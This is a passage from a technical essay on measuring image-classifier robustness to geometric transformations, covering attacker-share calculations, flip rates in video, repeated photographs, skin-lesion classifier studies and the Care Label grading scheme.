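They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and hopes for an error. This can work against any classifier that makes errors, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes it easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, takes a different view of such trade-offs. He argues that ordinary test sets do not necessarily reflect the conditions of use, and that for security, whether errors are repeatable and easy to find matters more than what fraction of possible inputs cause them. He recommends estimating how often an attacker is present.

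Suppose an attacker finds the worst pose for a share q of the pictures, and the rest arrive untransformed. Then

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × grid accuracy.

Applied to the networks of Engstrom and colleagues, this formula gives the share of attacked pictures above which each special training method beats standard training:

| Training method | Change in ordinary accuracy | Change in grid accuracy | Worthwhile if q exceeds |
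|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial pixel changes | −12.4 points | +3.2 points | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | −2.6 points | +56.1 points | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | −1.3 points | +66.4 points | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | −10.0 points | +1.5 points | 87% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | +0.2 points | +21.3 points | 0% |

The result depends on the poses of the other pictures. If they are randomly posed rather than untransformed, random augmentation on ImageNet is worthwhile for any q, because it raises random accuracy. Even a rough estimate of these poses can therefore matter more than a precise estimate of q.

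### One photograph in an arbitrary pose

Someone using an app to identify a plant from one photograph doesn't know which angles cause errors. The pose is therefore effectively random, and random accuracy is the right kind of measurement, but the random poses should follow the distribution of poses in users' photographs.

Suppose a classifier makes these errors:

| Tilt | Error rate | Share of a uniform test up to 30° | Share of users' photographs |
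|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5° | 5% | 17% | 80% |
| 5° to 15° | 10% | 33% | 15% |
| 15° to 30° | 30% | 50% | 5% |

The uniform test gives an error rate of 19%, but users would see 7%. A developer who records the error rate for each range of angles can calculate both figures from the same test. Measuring the tilt of a few hundred real photographs would be enough for a rough estimate of the last column.

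Which classifier is better can depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that, on the same skin photographs, network A misses 4 melanomas and raises 20 false alarms, while network B misses 8 melanomas and raises 8 false alarms. B makes fewer errors (16 against 24). But if a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 100 false alarms and B's to 168. An average-case test for this purpose should therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately.

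### A stream of frames

A classifier that watches a moving scene produces a new label for each frame. The flip probability suits this situation better than accuracy on single pictures, but it doesn't show how many sequences are affected. ResNet-50's label flips at 4.8% of one-pixel steps on ImageNet-P, which gives an average of about 1.4 flips in 30 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of a flip, the share of sequences with at least one flip would be

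1 − (1 − 0.048)³⁰ = 77%.

In practice failures are concentrated in some pictures, so the flips probably cluster too. The average stays at 1.4 flips in each of these cases:

| How the flips are spread | Sequences with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| Every sequence flips at 4.8% of steps | 77% |
| Half flip at 9.6% of steps, the rest never | 48% |
| A fifth flip at 24% of steps, the rest never | 20% |

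With an average flip rate of 4.8% per step, the share of sequences that flip at least once could be anywhere from 4.8% to 100%. It is 4.8% if the same sequences flip at every step and the rest never flip, and 100% if every sequence has one or two flips. Counting the sequences with at least one flip gives the actual share and requires no further runs of the classifier.

The consequences also depend on how the system combines frames. Suppose a camera sees an obstacle in five frames and the classifier misses it in 10% of frames:

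| What the system needs | Missed obstacles, independent errors | Missed obstacles, same error in all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| One correct frame | 0.001% | 10% |
| A majority of correct frames | 0.9% | 10% |
| Five correct frames | 41% | 10% |

If a system needs every frame to be correct, the appropriate measurement is the worst case over the recorded frames, such as the pm-k score from the tests with human-reviewed video. If one correct frame is enough, the appropriate measurement is the share of obstacles that the classifier misses in every frame. But a system that acts on one frame also acts on a single false alarm, so scenes without an obstacle still require the worst-case measurement.

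Combining predictions across frames can also reverse a ranking of networks by flips. Suppose the correct label is A, and one network outputs A A B A A, which has two flips, while another outputs A A B B B, which has one. A majority vote over each group of three neighbouring frames turns the first sequence into A A A and the second into A B B. The vote removes the brief error but not the longer one, so the network with more flips does better. A developer should therefore test the whole system, including the vote.

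The video sequences should preferably come from the camera that will be used in deployment. Robustness to small shifts had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness on YouTube video, but much of this correlation may be due to differences in accuracy between classifiers, so a shift test is a doubtful substitute for testing on video.

### Someone who can try again

In some settings, a person can retake or edit a picture until the classifier gives the answer they want. They may do this without malice, as when someone worried about a mole photographs it repeatedly and trusts the one reassuring result.

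If the classifier fails in 2% of the possible poses, ten independent attempts have an 18% chance of finding at least one failure, and fifty have a 64% chance. Worst-of-k is therefore a natural measurement when people retake a photograph by hand, with k set to the number of attempts the system allows.

A failure that occurs only at a tilt of 12.3 degrees is hard to hit with a handheld camera, but someone who edits the image file can reproduce it exactly every time. Goodfellow's point about repeatable errors applies here, because even a tiny failure fraction is enough to exploit. Grid accuracy, with a fine grid and a wide range, fits this case better than worst-of-10.

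Neither measurement covers everything such a person could do:

- The person can also choose which picture to start from. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling an app that recognises hot dogs, apparently without any special expertise. One showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume.
- The person can combine a rotation with other changes. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across MNIST digits to attack a network that resists small pixel changes, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.
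- The person may need one particular label. A worst-case test counts any wrong label, so with 1,000 categories it can overstate this risk. With two categories, such as "harmless" and "suspicious", there is no difference.

Gilmer and colleagues also suggest a check on the search. If a more powerful attacker seems to do less damage than a weaker one, the test is incomplete. The gradient search by Engstrom and colleagues failed this check on CIFAR-10, where it did less damage than a single random transformation even though it had full access to the network.

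Limiting the number of attempts directly lowers the risk. A system can also average the scores from all attempts instead of using only the latest score, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky photograph.

### Field evidence from skin-lesion classifiers

Dermatology is a good test of these distinctions, because doctors often photograph the same lesion several times. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The networks did about as well as dermatologists on standard test pictures. The main network classified a lesion as suspicious if its melanoma score exceeded 20.9%, the threshold at which it matched the dermatologists' sensitivity (the share of melanomas caught) on pictures from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco.

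The hospital had several photographs of each of 79 lesions, taken during the same visit at different angles or magnifications. The network labeled 24 of these lesions (30%) inconsistently. Young and colleagues also rotated and mirrored pictures of 101 lesions and changed their brightness and contrast. The network labeled 16 of those lesions (16%) inconsistently. Across all their test collections, such artificial changes led to errors for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, even though training had included the same kinds of change.

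These are worst-case figures, since one changed label is enough for a lesion to count as inconsistent. The median score change under the artificial changes was only 0.014, but even a small change can alter the label if the score is close to the threshold. The figures therefore depend on the threshold as well as the network, and moving the threshold would change which lesions count as inconsistent. With 79 lesions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

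Averaging the scores of several transformed copies of each image did not improve how well the network separated melanomas from moles. That measure depends on how the network ranks different lesions, not on whether one lesion keeps its label, so the result doesn't show that averaging is useless.

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network and tested their stability on two sets of images, one with artificial rotations and zooms and one with repeated photographs of the same lesions. All three types were unstable on both sets. Extra augmentation, averaging predictions over transformed copies and anti-aliasing each helped somewhat, but only slightly on the repeated photographs, so a developer who had used only the artificial test would have overestimated the benefit.

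A related 2021 benchmark, *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, includes a set of perturbed images called SAM-P, but its public release omits the correct diagnoses. Without them, outside researchers can count label changes but cannot check whether a stable label is correct.

#### A certified product

In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier with a European medical device certificate. They took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions at Heidelberg University Hospital, repeating photographs, rotating the camera in 90-degree steps and using two magnifications. On the first picture of each lesion, the classifier correctly identified 91.9% of the malignant lesions and 87.8% of the benign ones, misclassifying about 11% of all lesions.

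Another picture of the same lesion changed the label with a probability of 7.5%, or about one picture in 13. The malignancy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.10 on average. Zimmermann and colleagues describe this as high robustness, but recommend using the classifier only to support doctors' decisions.

The 7.5% in the Heidelberg data is an average over pictures, while the 30% found by Young and colleagues is the share of lesions with any inconsistency, so the two cannot be compared directly. The Heidelberg data contain about six further pictures per lesion. If label changes were independent, 37% of lesions would have at least one change, and if they cluster, fewer would. The two figures therefore do not show that the product is more stable than the networks from 2021, though it may well be.

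Zimmermann and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.872, which compares the differences in score between lesions with those between pictures of the same lesion. A value of 1 would mean that every picture of a lesion gets the same score. The correlation can be high simply because clear melanomas score near 1 and clear moles near 0, even if the labels of borderline lesions often change between pictures. A clinic needs to know about the borderline lesions, so the probability of a label change is more useful.

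#### Rules for repeated photographs

University Hospital Basel's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains 585 photographs from a clinical study of two commercial classifiers, published in 2024. The researchers took 117 series of five consecutive photographs, covering 116 lesions on 66 patients. They arranged a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a classifier gave two consecutive elevated risk scores.

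The second condition is a rule for combining frames. If a harmless mole had an independent 10% chance of an elevated score on each of five photographs, the chance of at least one elevated score would be 41%, but the chance of two in a row would be only 3.7%. Requiring two in a row would miss melanomas that get only one elevated score, so the value of this rule depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than an unnecessary biopsy.

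Geometric changes are only one source of risk in these settings. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI* varied the colour and sharpness of skin images and found that hue and brightness had the largest effects on the melanoma score, while sharpness had almost none. In a clinic where lighting varies, even a perfectly rotation-invariant classifier could therefore change many of its labels.

Young and colleagues propose that developers report robustness, along with accuracy and calibration, before clinical use. They also want classifiers to detect unsuitable pictures and either request a new photograph or refer the case to a doctor. Doing so could remove many label changes near the threshold, but it requires reliable confidence estimates. On the veterans' hospital pictures, their main network was 77.2% accurate, although its confidence scores implied 90.7%.

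### How the Care Label grades robustness

Most buyers of a classifier will not run such tests themselves. *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) proposes a label like those on electrical appliances, with grades from A (best) to D. The label covers accuracy, running time, memory, energy use and robustness. The robustness part has three tests: the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, the flip probability on ImageNet-P, and a search for the smallest harmful pixel noise.

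Morik and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks and graded each relative to the other three. The flip probability was 0.11 for AlexNet, 0.08 for ResNet-18 and 0.07 for MobileNetV3. For robustness, MobileNetV3 received A and B grades, and ResNet-18 received C and D. They conclude that ResNet-18 should not be used in safety-critical areas.

That warning may be right, but a relative grade is weak evidence for it. The two flip probabilities differ by only one percentage point, and over 30 steps they give averages of 2.4 and 2.1 flips. Neither seems acceptable for a system that acts on every frame. If the comparison also included ten networks that flip less often, MobileNetV3 would lose its high grade without any change in its behaviour. Grading against fixed limits for each use, such as a maximum share of sequences with a flip, would avoid this.

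The label includes average-case flips and worst-case pixel noise, but no worst-case test of shifts or rotations. Its flip probability, like the mean flip rate, covers both geometric and non-geometric changes, so a buyer cannot tell from it how a network handles a tilted camera.

### What a useful report would state

A short table can hold the main results. The standard MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues provides an example:

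| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Transformation set | Rotations up to 30°, shifts up to 3 pixels, on 28-pixel images |
| Border and interpolation | Black filling, bilinear interpolation |
| Accuracy without transformation | 99.3% |
| Average case | 94.2% correct under one random transformation |
| Worst case | 26.0% correct at all 775 grid points |
| Spread of failure fractions | About 10% of the digits labelled correctly at first fail at 20% or more of the grid points |

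For a classifier with an adjustable threshold, such as one for skin lesions, the report should state the threshold and list missed cases and false alarms separately. For video, it should give the share of sequences in which the prediction flips at least once, both before and after the system combines frames.

Developers could also publish the result for every picture under every transformation. For the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set and 775 transformations, recording only right or wrong takes less than one megabyte. Users could then weight the transformations by how often their cameras produce them, or calculate worst-of-k for the number of attempts they allow.
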